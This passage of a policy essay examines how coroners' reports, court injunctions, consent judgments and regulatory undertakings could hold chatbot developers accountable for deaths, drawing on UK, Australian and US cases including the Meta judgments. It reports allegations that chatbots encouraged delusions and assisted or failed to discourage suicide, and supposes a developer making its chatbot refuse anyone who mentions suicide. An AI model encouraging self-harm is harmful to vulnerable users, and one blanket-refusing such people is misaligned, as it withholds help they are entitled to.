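Only 29% of the required replies arrived within 56 days. Another 11% were late and 60% were missing. The private companies had a low reply rate, but there were only four of them, and one more reply would have doubled it. The NHS figure is more reliable. It is also discouraging, because NHS bodies receive the most reports and have had the most practice at answering them.

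*Organisational learning, or organised irresponsibility?* (2023) found a higher reply rate in a somewhat larger sample. It examined 214 PFD reports about deaths between 2010 and 2020 that the judiciary's website had filed under mental health. There were 210 replies and 135 instances in which an organisation had not replied or its reply was not on the website, a reply rate of about 61%. Rates again varied by type of recipient, with local authorities replying 66% of the time and NHS trusts 47%, according to figures that Edwards, Meudell and colleagues (2025) took from the study in *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services*.

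Both studies counted only published replies, so the true reply rates are probably higher. A reply is missing from the website if the coroner's office never forwarded it or the Chief Coroner decided not to publish it, even though the organisation met its duty to reply. Some replies counted as late may have been on time, because a coroner can extend the deadline.

The Chief Coroner's list of non-responders gives a very different impression. According to Ashfords' *Dodging the ‘badge of dishonour’* (2025), whose title quotes the Chief Coroner, the first list was published on 1 January 2025 and named 37 bodies that had failed to answer reports in 2024, 17 of them in healthcare. If coroners sent about 569 reports that year, each to a single recipient, and each of the 37 missed only one reply, the non-reply rate would be under 7%. The actual rate could be lower, because many reports go to several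 recipients, or higher, because some of the 37 may have ignored more than one report.

Recipients may have become better at replying since 2019, but that is unlikely to account for a fall from 60% to 7%. Lost and unpublished replies probably explain part of the gap. The list may also be incomplete, because it includes only cases in which a coroner's office has confirmed that no reply arrived. If an overworked office doesn't check its files, the list will omit every organisation in its area that failed to reply.

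The list of non-responses now comes out every six months, as Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026) noted. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026), published on 30 June, covers replies due between mid-December 2025 and mid-June 2026 and includes NHS England. The Chief Coroner removes an organisation's name once its reply arrives, which gives late organisations a reason to reply. However, anyone who wants to know how often a company replied late has to keep old copies of the list.

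### What the replies contain

An organisation can come off the list of non-responders by sending a reply that promises nothing. *Organisational learning, or organised irresponsibility?* is more useful on the content of replies than on reply rates, because its researchers read all 210 replies and sorted them by theme.

They found that many replies were generic, especially those from national bodies. The Department of Health and NHS England cited the same national plans in response to different failures. NHS England pointed to the same £400 million fund in two cases, once to address a shortage of hospital beds and once as an investment in community nursing. Local organisations tended to be more specific. After a woman died following a mental health crisis during childbirth, the local NHS commissioners on the Wirral, in north-west England, identified a need for a specialist midwife. The Department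 of Health replied that services in Manchester, 39 miles away, already covered the area.

Other organisations blamed somebody else or cited an existing policy that had not protected the person who died. In earlier work by Ferner and colleagues on deaths from medication errors, 44% of replies did not address the coroner's concerns.

Because the study examined only documents, it can't show how often a vague letter hid a real improvement, or how often a specific one came to nothing. The replies also came mainly from public bodies that share patients, budgets and responsibilities, so each can easily point to another. A chatbot developer has fewer others to blame, although it can still point to the user, the parents or the health service. It could also very easily cite an existing policy. OpenAI publishes a great deal about its safeguards, and a lawyer could assemble a fluent reply from those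 posts without committing the company to anything new. A coroner would need to ask precise questions to prevent this. A question about how the model performs in conversations lasting several months, for example, would be harder to answer with a general statement about safety.

### Recommendations in Victoria

Coroners in Victoria, Australia, can recommend a specific change. Since November 2009, public bodies that receive a recommendation have had to reply in writing within three months, stating what, if anything, they have done about it. They are free to refuse the change. The coroners' court publishes the replies online. Because the coroner specifies a change, researchers can later check whether it happened and calculate an implementation rate.

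Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *What happens to coroners' recommendations for improving public health and safety?*, invited 153 recipients of recommendations made in the first 33 months of the new system to take part in a survey. They waited at least six months after each case to give recipients time to act. The 90 who took part had received 164 recommendations arising from 86 deaths.

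The organisations reported that they had accepted and implemented 37% of the recommendations and rejected 27%. They said they had already made the changes recommended in the other 36%, most often because of their own internal investigations. However, in nine of the 60 cases counted as implemented, the organisation had decided to act but was still considering how. Without those nine, the implementation rate is 31%.

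Even 37% may be too high for recipients in general. The organisations reported on their own conduct, and only those that had already replied to the coroner were eligible. Three others, which had received recommendations in 34 cases between them, opted out before the survey began. But the figure also leaves out some of the coroners' influence. Of the 59 changes that organisations had already made, respondents named the coroner's investigation as a prompt for 12 and said they had made six in anticipation of the recommendation. Some organisations evidently start making changes once they know a coroner is investigating.

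It is doubtful that making replies compulsory increased implementation. Before the duty existed, a 2008 study by Watterson and colleagues found that organisations in Victoria accepted 39% of recommendations in whole or in part. Sutherland and colleagues caution against comparing the two figures directly, and the earlier one includes partial acceptance. Still, if compulsory replies had greatly changed how organisations behaved, the later figure should have been well above the earlier one.

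The reasons for refusal give some support to the English rule against prescribing remedies. Organisations said that 18 of the 45 rejected recommendations were logistically unworkable and that 16 were irrelevant to their operations. Coroners who recommend changes to AI models would probably make similar mistakes. They might ask a developer to delete a dangerous behaviour as if it were a single line of code. It would be safer to recommend testing for a particular failure before each release, because outsiders can check whether this is done and engineers can still choose how to fix the problem.

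The 37% figure is an imperfect guide to AI developers. Most of the accepted recommendations led to staff training or new policies, and only five of the 60 involved changing equipment or a product. A change to a chatbot can reach every user within days, whereas a hospital has to train each new nurse. But the next model release can undo the change just as fast. Only five of the 90 organisations were private companies, and a duty aimed at public bodies may not bind a chatbot developer. The English duty is better here because it applies to any person or organisation with the power to act.

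In Victoria, too, the recommendations came slowly, an average of almost 35 months after the death. By then, a developer might have replaced its model several times. Coroners in most Canadian provinces can also make recommendations, and British Columbia's inquest into the 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge could lead to recommendations for an AI developer.

### When the concern is technology

Coroners in England have begun to report on online services, with mixed results. Chloe Macdermott died by suicide in May 2021, aged 43. In December 2023, *Chloe Macdermott* (Rogers, 2023) raised concerns about an online forum where users encouraged suicide, and about the sale of a product through Amazon's American site. The forum had no age restrictions, no prominent links to sources of help and no effective removal of harmful posts. Rogers, an assistant coroner, sent the report to Google, Amazon, the communications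 regulator Ofcom, three government departments and two police bodies, but not to the forum, and left each recipient to answer whatever was relevant to it.

None of the concerns still visible in the published version mentions Google, so readers can't tell what Rogers wanted it to put right, which makes any answer difficult to judge. The Chief Coroner has good reason to remove the names of websites and products that people have used to plan a death. If someone had used a chatbot to plan a suicide, the Chief Coroner might remove its name from the published concerns under the same policy, and readers would have to guess the product from the list of recipients.

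A coroner can raise a concern about technology companies without sending it to any of them. Oliver Gorman was 12 when he died by misadventure in May 2025 after misusing an aerosol. His school gave evidence that the practice was widespread on social media, particularly TikTok, but nobody could get into his phone to find out whether he had seen it there. Bridgman (2025), in *Oliver Gorman*, wrote that such content would go on killing young people unless platforms took responsibility for it, either voluntarily or through government action. Bridgman thought voluntary action "seems unlikely" and sent the report to three government departments and the aerosol manufacturers' trade body, but not to TikTok.

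That was a defensible choice, since ministers can change the law for every platform at once, but it meant that TikTok had no duty to reply. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport (2026) replied on 6 January, a week after the 56-day deadline. The minister apologised for the delay and said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was responsible for online safety and would write separately "within the statutory timeframe", which had already ended unless the coroner had granted an extension. The science department, the trade body and the business department's product-safety office also replied, so this case would count as a 100% reply rate.

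Government departments can take much longer to reply. On 4 September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) replied to a report on the death of Guy Scotchford. The report is numbered 2024-0047, which places it early in 2024. The reply set out the protections in the Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on harmful online content. The delay may not be the department's fault, since the coroner could have added it as a recipient later.

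Google, which develops AI models, has received PFD reports, including the Macdermott report and Gritt (2025), in *Leo Barber*, which was addressed to Google alone and concerned a suicide forum and coroners' access to online data. Neither report concerned an AI model, so Google did not have to answer questions about how it trains one. No PFD report to OpenAI, Character.AI or any other company about its chatbot has come to light, so nobody yet knows how a developer would answer one.

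At the inquest into Luca Walker's death in March 2026, an English coroner voiced concern about ChatGPT but reportedly felt unable to act. The law does not seem to have prevented the coroner from sending a report. A coroner can write to anyone who may have the power to reduce a risk, and does not have to understand the technology well enough to propose a solution. If OpenAI seemed too remote, the coroner could have written to the science department or Ofcom.

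The coroner may have thought that a letter would achieve nothing, which the law allows coroners to consider. OpenAI's quick response to the Raine lawsuit suggests that this was too pessimistic. A coroner may also reasonably feel that one inquest is a poor basis for telling a company with hundreds of millions of users that its product is dangerous, but the low threshold exists for such cases. Without a PFD report, the developer has no report to reply to, and the concern is missing from the public database, where another coroner with a similar case might have found it.

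### Publicity without enforcement

Some evidence supports relying on publicity. In the Victorian survey, organisations rated the damage to their reputation from doing nothing as an important reason for accepting 37 of the 60 recommendations. For 31, an important reason was knowing that their reply was compulsory and would appear online. The true numbers could be higher, because respondents may have been reluctant to admit to such motives. But almost all of them also said that they wanted to prevent further deaths.

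A consumer technology company probably cares more about its public image than a hospital trust does, because its users can leave. PFD reports also have an advantage over lawsuits, because a company can settle a family's lawsuit without admitting liability but can't pay a coroner to drop a concern. It has to reply or risk appearing on the list of those that didn't. Because anyone can search the reports, researchers and journalists can connect deaths examined by different coroners. California's SB 53 provides no way to do this.

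Critics can point to Anis and colleagues' finding that coroners repeatedly raised similar concerns and rarely identified a hazard that existing guidance didn't already cover. The researchers suggested that this was partly because most reports went to local organisations, so the lessons did not spread. In the report on Oliver Gorman, Bridgman noted a number of similar deaths in recent years and added that "nothing appears to have changed". The local reach of reports would matter less with a chatbot, since one developer controls the product everywhere, but warnings could still recur if the developer treated each death as an unusual case.

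There is very little evidence about whether PFD reports reduce deaths. Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths?*, reviewed published analyses of PFD reports on mental health and suicide, and noted how little was known about whether the system works. Even when a change follows a report, it can be hard to tell whether the report caused it. Anis and colleagues describe a 2018 report that raised concerns about a drug that reverses the effects of blood thinners. The body that assesses medicines for the NHS later appraised the drug and published guidance in 2021, and hospitals began to introduce it. The researchers could not tell whether the coroner's report had led to any of this, and the medicines regulator's reply was not on the website.

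On this evidence, publicity leads to replies more reliably than to changes. The reports are still useful, since they cost little and oblige an organisation to state its position. The system most obviously lacks someone to write to each recipient when its own timetable runs out, ask whether it did what it had promised, and publish the answer. This would require no power to dictate how anyone designs a product. For an AI developer, the follow-up would also have to check whether the change is still present in the model people are using by then.

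## Court orders and consent judgments

A coroner's role ends once the report is sent, but a court can keep control of a case for years after ordering a company to act, and can penalise the company for disobeying. At least one court has already used this power over a chatbot. On 6 August 2026 Bryan Biedscheid, a judge in Santa Fe, ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to "prohibit and prevent" users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with its AI chatbots. The requirement is one paragraph of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), which is mostly about social media. The case did not concern a death. No known order has required OpenAI or Character.AI to change a chatbot.

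### From complaint to order

A plaintiff normally asks for an injunction in the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. Injunctions exist to prevent future harm, so in a US federal court the plaintiff must usually face a real threat of being harmed again. This is a problem for bereaved parents, because the harm to their child is in the past. Some state consumer laws are less strict, and an attorney general can sue on behalf of the public.

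New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. He argued that Meta had misled consumers about the risks of its platforms and that the platforms were a public nuisance. Public nuisance is an old legal category for conduct that damages a whole community, such as pollution. A court can order those responsible for a nuisance to "abate" it, or clean it up.

The company usually starts by asking the judge to dismiss the case. Social media companies used to win at this stage by citing the First Amendment, which protects speech, and Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Chapman, Cooper and colleagues report in *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026) that courts increasingly let such claims go ahead. The first lawsuit against a chatbot company, over the death of Sewell Setzer III, got past this stage in May 2025.

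Discovery comes next, when each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath. This can show outsiders internal tests and warnings that families almost never see. The evidence against Meta included a 2019 internal document recording that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In a chatbot case, the equivalent might be a record of how often a model's safeguards failed in long conversations.

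New Mexico's trial against Meta had two parts because juries can impose penalties but only judges can issue injunctions. In March 2026 the jury found 75,000 violations of consumer law and set the penalty at $375 million. Judge Biedscheid then heard the nuisance claim without a jury. He ordered Meta to change its products and to pay $567 million into a fund, about three-quarters of it for treating young people. The case had taken two years and eight months.

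### Wording, checking and ending an order

An order has to be precise, because a judge can't fairly punish a company for breaking an unclear rule. Biedscheid rejected the state's proposals for Meta's recommendation algorithms as "vague and aspirational". Several requirements he imposed are easy to check. For instance, Meta must limit under-18s to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, and have a person review every report of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours.

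The chatbot requirement is looser. It doesn't define a romantic exchange or include a test for one. The word "prevent" also allows no errors, though no developer can guarantee every reply from a system that generates each one anew. Another provision would suit AI developers better. Until the order expires, Meta may not weaken its minimum protections for adolescents unless the state agrees in writing or the court allows it. If a similar clause covered a chatbot's safeguards, a developer would be in breach if it lost one in a model update.

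Torrez also asked for an independent monitor, an outside person or firm to check compliance. Biedscheid refused because the state had not explained clearly what the monitor would measure or what would count as compliance, and because the order covered so many subjects that one monitor was unlikely to be useful in all of them. Meta must instead file a progress report with the court every June and December, and the state can ask any agency it chooses to review Meta's performance. The judge may still appoint a monitor for a requirement that keeps causing disputes. For now, the state depends heavily on Meta's own reports, and few state agencies employ people who could test a chatbot.

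To have a company held in contempt, the plaintiff usually has to prove the breach by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil trials. Some US courts excuse a company that took all reasonable steps to comply and failed only in minor ways. A developer would almost certainly raise this defence each time its chatbot gave a forbidden reply, and the defence would sometimes be valid. It would be much harder to defend skipping a test that the court had ordered.

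Orders end when their term runs out, or earlier if a judge accepts that circumstances have changed enough. A developer could argue that retiring the model involved in a death was such a change. A plaintiff can guard against this by asking for an order that covers the developer's service rather than one named model.

The New Mexico order lasts five years, although this period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Meta has said it will appeal. Education Week (2026) noted that the company has no deadline for introducing the changes, which would apply only to children in New Mexico. It is therefore unclear whether the order has changed any chatbot yet.

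### Why families' cases usually end in money

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with the Setzer family and several other families. The terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether either company promised the families any changes to its product. Judges also don't normally supervise promises made in private settlements of this kind.

Wrongful-death law exists mainly to compensate relatives, and most of the people involved have reasons to settle for money. A family that holds out for an injunction may lose at trial, after years of discussing the death in public. Its lawyers typically take a share of the money recovered, and a safety measure such as an age check adds nothing to that share. The company may pay extra to avoid a trial that would expose its internal documents. It is hard to blame a family for accepting a settlement, but the public loses the evidence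 and any chance of a court-ordered change.

Winning a lawsuit doesn't necessarily change the product either. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a plaintiff who had sued Meta and YouTube over social media addiction. Such an award doesn't oblige the companies to redesign anything, though it may worry them. Chapman and colleagues argue from the history of tobacco, pharmaceutical and e-cigarette lawsuits that damages alone did not end harmful business practices, and that companies with large profits can absorb them.

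Even a family that won an injunction would struggle to monitor compliance. Chapman and colleagues think that attorneys general and regulators are better placed than private plaintiffs to enforce requirements for continuing measurement, because someone has to keep watching for years. Private plaintiffs have sometimes obtained design changes, however. A class action against the video-calling company Zoom led to extensive changes to its security settings and a system for handling complaints about disrupted meetings. But the Zoom plaintiffs sued on behalf of a large group of users, many of whom could still benefit from better settings. A bereaved family would be seeking changes that help only other people, though many of the families suing AI companies evidently value such changes, since they have asked for them.

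### The cases against OpenAI and Character.AI

California has grouped families' lawsuits against OpenAI into one proceeding, JCCP 5431, so that a single judge in San Francisco can handle the questions they share. The proceeding is still at an early stage, and the court has not ordered the changes that Adam Raine's parents want.

The equivalent federal proceeding over social media gives some idea of how long this could take. It began in October 2022, and its first test case was due for trial in June 2026. All four companies settled with the plaintiff, a Kentucky school district, before trial, and the next trial is scheduled for February 2027, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). At that pace, the first trial in the ChatGPT proceeding would come in 2029 or later. It could come sooner, because judges have already worked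 through many of the same legal arguments.

State attorneys general seem more likely than families to win the first injunction, because they sue for the public and can seek penalties without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, after the company barred under-18s from open-ended chat, so the state will have to persuade a judge that a permanent injunction is still needed to keep them out. Its allegation that the age checks don't work will be very important to that argument.

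Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, two months after announcing a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged influence on a person accused of a mass shooting. Bernard and Hendrix reported that the eight states that sued in October accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that its protections for different age groups lead the industry and that it wants to work with the states on policies for all AI companies. None of these cases is known to have produced an injunction.

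The remedies states can obtain will depend partly on the kind of wrong they prove. The New Mexico jury had to estimate how many under-18s had used Meta's platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, but it did not have to decide whether Instagram had injured any particular child. That is easier to prove than causation, but the natural remedy for misleading people is to inform them. Biedscheid called accurate disclosure and education "fundamental forms of relief" because they matched the consumer claims, and based the product changes on the nuisance claim. An attorney general who wants a developer to retrain a model would therefore be unwise to rely on a deception claim alone.

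### The Meta consent judgment

Three weeks after the New Mexico order, Meta settled with more than 50 other attorneys general. Four states had taken it to trial in Oakland in mid-August, alleging that it had misled the public about the risks to teenagers. They and other states also accused it of collecting data on children under 13 without parental consent. On 25 August the states' lawyers questioned an Instagram design director about a 2023 slide that read "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." The director didn't remember writing it. The judge received the settlement at six the next morning.

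Meta denied liability but agreed to change its products and pay about $12 billion over ten years, or up to $17 billion if its competitors accept similar terms. The agreement is the closest model for a settlement between the states and an AI developer, although it does not cover Meta's chatbots.

| | New Mexico order | Multistate consent judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Judge's decision after a trial | Agreement reached during a trial |
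| Time limit for under-18s | 90 hours a month | 2 hours a day, unless a parent changes it |
| Nights | No notifications from 10pm to 7am, with some exceptions | No access from midnight to 6am, unless a parent changes it |
| Chatbots | No romantic or sexualised exchanges with under-18s | Not covered |
| Duration | 5 years | 10 years for most obligations |
| Outside check | None at first | Independent auditor |
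| Reporting | Company reports filed with the court twice a year | Confidential audit reports with public summaries |
| Status | Meta said it would appeal | In force |

The agreement became a consent judgment on 26 August, when a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, entered it as the court's order. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), which Meta and 29 states filed together, the terms of a settlement must be fair, reasonable and equitable, must not break the law or offend public policy, and must fall within the general scope of the case. The judge doesn't have to think the settlement is the best one available. According to the motion, the two sides had negotiated for more than two years with the help of technical experts.

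Gonzalez Rogers questioned the lawyers that morning about ways around the parental controls, and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise them. But she said she would not prolong such a complicated case "for a tweak", and entered the judgment later that day. Although she had overseen the litigation for years, nobody can find out in a day whether an age check works, so the technical quality of a consent judgment depends almost entirely on what the parties negotiated beforehand. Attorneys general negotiating with an AI developer would need their own engineers well before any document reached a judge.

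Most of the changes are not yet due. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the judgment gave Meta six months to make its product changes. Meta has a year to introduce a system that distinguishes children, teenagers and adults. It is therefore too early to calculate an implementation rate, and any effect on teenagers' health will take even longer to measure.

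Some terms also depend on what other companies do. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta must tighten the daily limit and lengthen the night-time block if TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by equivalent rules. The Daily Journal instead describes the stricter limits, one hour a day and a block from 10pm to 7am, as starting after five years. An AI developer would probably ask for a similar clause, since users who dislike a restriction can switch to another chatbot in minutes. Such a condition makes some sense for a limit on screen time, but it would be much harder to justify for a safeguard against encouraging suicide, which a developer should repair whether or not its competitors do.

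### Who checks Meta, and who can complain

Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices will jointly choose the auditor. The auditor can examine raw data and internal documents, speak to staff, and take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it. Bansal and Hendrix note that the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. If Meta ignored a recommendation, the states would have to decide whether it had violated the judgment and then go back to court.

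Only the participating governments and the courts can enforce the judgment. It gives private parties no new right to sue over a breach but leaves their own claims intact, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Parents who found a promised safeguard missing could therefore complain to their attorney general, or sue over an injury to their own child, but they could not ask the judge to enforce the promise.

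The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology policy, welcomed the settlement but objected to several parts of it. Its main complaint, in *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design*, is that the algorithm that chooses what teenagers see is largely unchanged. Meta only has to remind them four times a year that they can switch to a chronological feed, and the institute doubts that many will. Internal Meta figures disclosed in litigation put take-up of some optional safety tools below 2%, and fewer than 1% of young US users were enrolled in parental supervision.

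These figures are discouraging for anyone relying on ChatGPT's parental controls, which work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts. People may use the two products differently, and a parent worried about suicide has a stronger motive to use controls than one worried about screen time. But unless OpenAI publishes its own figure, there is no good reason to assume that most families at risk have turned the controls on.

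The institute also wants the auditor to measure whether the changes work, not just whether Meta has made them. It isn't yet clear whether the auditor will have enough access and independence to do this, or how much the public summaries will reveal. Live Science's *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough* adds that Meta can withhold information it considers proprietary, and that the requirement for an auditor may lapse after five years. Most of the obligations could then continue for several years without independent checks. In an AI case, it would make more sense for the checks to last as long as the obligations, because each new model could bring back the original fault.

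### What nearly 100 earlier remedies contained

Three months before the Meta settlement, the institute and two partners published the review by Chapman and colleagues, who examined nearly 100 court-ordered and negotiated remedies from technology, tobacco, opioids, gambling, policing and other fields. They also interviewed people who had worked on complex cases and discussed a draft with more than 60 specialists. They recommend combining changes to the product, tools for users, and outside supervision of the company.

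They prefer remedies that change the defaults, since most users never alter a setting. For chatbots, they suggest giving minors a version without human-mimicking features, targeting replies that use emotional manipulation to prolong a conversation, and limiting what a chatbot can remember between sessions. The lawsuits describe someone becoming attached to a chatbot over months, and changes like these address that problem more directly than a crisis-line message does.

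The review also describes settlements that made four opioid manufacturers, including Teva and Janssen, stop rewarding employees for selling more opioids. A comparable order could bar an AI developer from paying staff bonuses for longer conversations. An outsider could check compliance from company records without understanding how the model works. The ban would also weaken the commercial motive for relaxing a safeguard once public attention had moved on.

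Chapman and colleagues recommend an independent monitor with the power to inspect records, interview employees and supervise audits. They want the audits to follow the company's product releases, and the auditors to have no financial reason to certify compliance. In the New Mexico case, the request for a monitor failed partly because there was no clear standard. A plaintiff seeking a monitor would do well to draft the tests before asking for one.

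The review rates two common remedies less favourably. Employee training appears in many Federal Trade Commission orders but has not produced structural change on its own. Asking users for consent tends to tire them until they stop paying attention. The review also cites a criticism that requirements for internal compliance programmes can become a box-ticking exercise.

One of its proposals would need adapting after a death. The reviewers want companies to keep some users on an unchanged version of a product for at least a year and compare those users' welfare with everyone else's. This is a good way to discover whether a new feature does harm, but if the change is a safeguard against suicide, withholding it from thousands of people for a year would be very hard to defend.

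The review shows what orders have contained, but it is much weaker evidence of which ones worked because it doesn't compare rates of harm before and after each remedy. Its recommendations rest on other research and on expert opinion. One of the review's partners, Tech Justice Law, represents people suing chatbot companies. A company's lawyers would be sure to raise this, though it doesn't invalidate the recommendations.

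### Police departments under court supervision

Research on US police departments offers some evidence that court orders have an effect. Since 1994 the US Department of Justice has been able to sue departments that repeatedly violate people's rights. Some cases end in a consent decree (another name for a consent judgment), usually with a monitor who reports to the judge. Others end in an agreement that no court supervises.

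In *Going Local*, a 2020 article in *Justice Quarterly*, Li Sian Goh found that police killings were about 29% lower than otherwise expected where a court had appointed a monitor, but found no clear reduction where there was no such monitoring. If the monitoring caused that difference, it would be a strong argument for putting an AI developer's promises under court supervision.

The difference could have other causes. The Justice Department did not assign supervision at random, and may have gone to court where the problems were worst or the city least cooperative. Killings may have been unusually high when the investigators arrived, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Only a few dozen departments have made agreements of either kind, and killings are rare enough in most of them for chance to affect the comparison. Decrees also tend to require more changes than unsupervised agreements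 do, so court supervision may explain only part of the difference.

Federal intervention may also have done harm in some cities. In *Policing the Police* (2020), Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer estimated that investigations that followed a widely publicised incident led to almost 900 additional homicides over two years. They suggested that this was because officers had sharply reduced their contact with the public. Other investigations were followed by less crime. A fatal AI incident is also likely to attract publicity, and a frightened developer could make a similar mistake by having its chatbot refuse to talk to anyone who mentions suicide.

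Police departments have been slow to comply with consent decrees. Los Angeles entered its decree in 2001, and the last obligations ended in 2013. Seattle's lasted from 2012 to 2025. Chapman and colleagues describe the results of police monitoring as uneven and note doubts about whether they justify the cost, which the city generally pays.

An AI developer could make a required change, or undo it, much faster than a police force. But Goh's measure of success, the number of police killings, would be harder to adapt to AI. Police killings usually leave a body, a report and an identifiable officer, so researchers can count them. Nobody has a comparable count of deaths to which chatbots contributed, and without one a court could supervise a developer for ten years without learning whether fewer people had died.

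### Should judges design products?

Meta told the New Mexico court that some of the state's demands were impossible, including a requirement to verify with 99% accuracy that children on its platforms were at least 13. Fox Business' *Meta threatens to pull Facebook and Instagram from New Mexico* reported that the company warned it might have to withdraw its apps from the state. Meta had an obvious interest in exaggerating, but Biedscheid accepted much of its underlying argument.

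The judge refused to restrict infinite scrolling and automatic video play, although he agreed that they contribute to compulsive use among adolescents. He reasoned that restricting only the one company before him could damage its business and send users to competitors. He also thought that such an order might violate the First Amendment and Section 230, and that rules for a whole industry should come from legislators or the executive. On age checks, he mostly ordered what Meta had proposed, though he called those measures "far from ideal or sufficient".

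A chatbot case would raise the same difficulties. A teenager who found ChatGPT too restrictive could switch to a less careful chatbot, and a judge in one US state has no authority over most of OpenAI's competitors. Judges are also generalists and will usually know less about training a model than any of the witnesses.

But a court can require a result and leave the method to the company's engineers, or choose between detailed proposals from the two sides, without designing anything itself. US courts have long approved settlements that change products, including some in which Honda and General Motors made concrete changes to their cars. And if a judge finds that a company's design broke the law but doesn't order a change, that same company still controls the design. A death case can also be narrower than New Mexico's. Ordering a company to repair one proven failure and keep testing for it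 would require less technical judgement than trying to make an entire platform safe for children.

Consent judgments avoid part of the objection, because the company has agreed to the changes and its engineers have usually helped to specify them, but the users have not agreed. An article in Lawfare objects that the Meta settlement hides "like" counts from teenagers by default even though a federal appeals court has provisionally blocked a similar provision in a California law. The article argues that if the Constitution prevents a state from passing a rule, the state shouldn't be able to obtain it through a settlement. This objection has some force for lawful speech that teenagers want to see, but it is weaker for a chatbot's replies to someone planning suicide, where a state has a much stronger reason to intervene.

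Courts have also not resolved whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output at all. Early in the Setzer case, the judge declined to hold that it does. The family and the companies then settled, so no appeals court will decide the question in that case.

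## Undertakings and other agreements with regulators

A regulator can sometimes avoid the delays of a lawsuit by offering to drop its case or accept a smaller penalty if the company makes a binding promise to change. As far as the public record shows, no chatbot developer has made such a promise because of a death. The evidence on whether companies keep these promises therefore comes from Australian business regulation, Facebook and the car industry.

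### How a promise replaces a lawsuit

Australia has the simplest version of these agreements. Since 1993 its competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, has been able to accept a written undertaking from a company on any matter it deals with. The ACCC investigates, often using its powers to demand documents, and tells the company which laws it may have broken. The company then offers an undertaking. The ACCC can't compel one and needn't accept it, so the two sides negotiate in private over what the company will change, by when, and who will check. Companies are usually reluctant to admit that they broke the law, and in some undertakings they acknowledge only that the regulator has concerns.

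Once the ACCC accepts an undertaking, it publishes the text on a public register and normally doesn't sue over the conduct. The company sends progress reports, often with reviews by an outside expert it pays. If the company breaks the undertaking, the ACCC can ask the Federal Court to order it to comply, compensate anyone harmed and hand over what it gained from the breach. The ACCC has to prove only that the company broke the undertaking, not that its original conduct was illegal. This would save much argument in an AI case, because proving that a developer skipped a promised safety test is much easier than proving that its chatbot contributed to a death.

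Regulators can enforce undertakings quickly. In December 2013 the supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths gave the ACCC undertakings to limit their fuel discounts. The ACCC took both to court within three months and had a ruling by April 2014, though it won only part of its case.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually can't fine a company the first time it deceives consumers, but it can negotiate a consent order. Its commissioners vote on the order, publish it for 30 days of public comment and then make it final. The FTC (2026) finished this process in August with Cox Media Group and two other firms, which will pay $930,000 over allegedly false claims about an AI-powered marketing service. Once an order is in force, the FTC can seek a penalty each time the company violates it.

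The road-safety regulator NHTSA can seek penalties from the start, and it settles these claims through consent orders in which the company agrees to pay money and take on extra duties. Some of these orders follow deaths. In 2014 General Motors admitted that it had failed to report a faulty ignition switch in time. It paid $35 million, then the legal maximum, and agreed to monthly meetings with the agency. The company's compensation fund later linked the fault to 124 deaths.

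Canada's federal privacy commissioner has the weakest powers of the four and cannot fine companies or order changes under the main privacy law for business. Since 2015, the commissioner has been able to sign compliance agreements with companies and ask the Federal Court to enforce any that a company breaks.

| Agreement | What can follow a breach | Usual duration | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|
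| Australian undertaking to the ACCC | Court order to comply, pay compensation and give up gains | Often 3 years for a compliance programme | Often a reviewer whom the company pays |
| Canadian privacy compliance agreement | Court order to comply | Varies; 6 years for the credit agency Equifax | Varies; outside audits for Equifax |
| FTC consent order | Penalties of more than $50,000 per violation | Usually 20 years | Assessments every two years in many privacy cases |
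| NHTSA consent order | Further penalties, sometimes agreed in advance | Usually 2 to 5 years | Independent monitor in some cases, otherwise reports and meetings |
| Voluntary commitment | No penalty for breaking the promise itself | As long as the company likes | None unless the company invites it |

In 2015 hackers published data on millions of users of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, and Toronto police said they had unconfirmed reports of two suicides linked to the leak. The following year the site's owner signed a compliance agreement in Canada, gave an enforceable undertaking in Australia and settled with the FTC under a federal court order. All three dealt with privacy, data security or deception, and none was designed to establish whether the leak had contributed to anyone's death. A chatbot developer could similarly settle a case that began with a death by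 agreeing to better age checks, without anyone finding out what went wrong in the conversations.

### The Australian record

Australian regulators have accepted undertakings for three decades, but good figures on compliance are scarce. The Australian National Audit Office (2015), in *Administration of Enforceable Undertakings*, found the financial regulator ASIC's administration of undertakings broadly sound. However, ASIC had not measured whether they improved companies' behaviour, even though it has far more experience with undertakings than any AI regulator.

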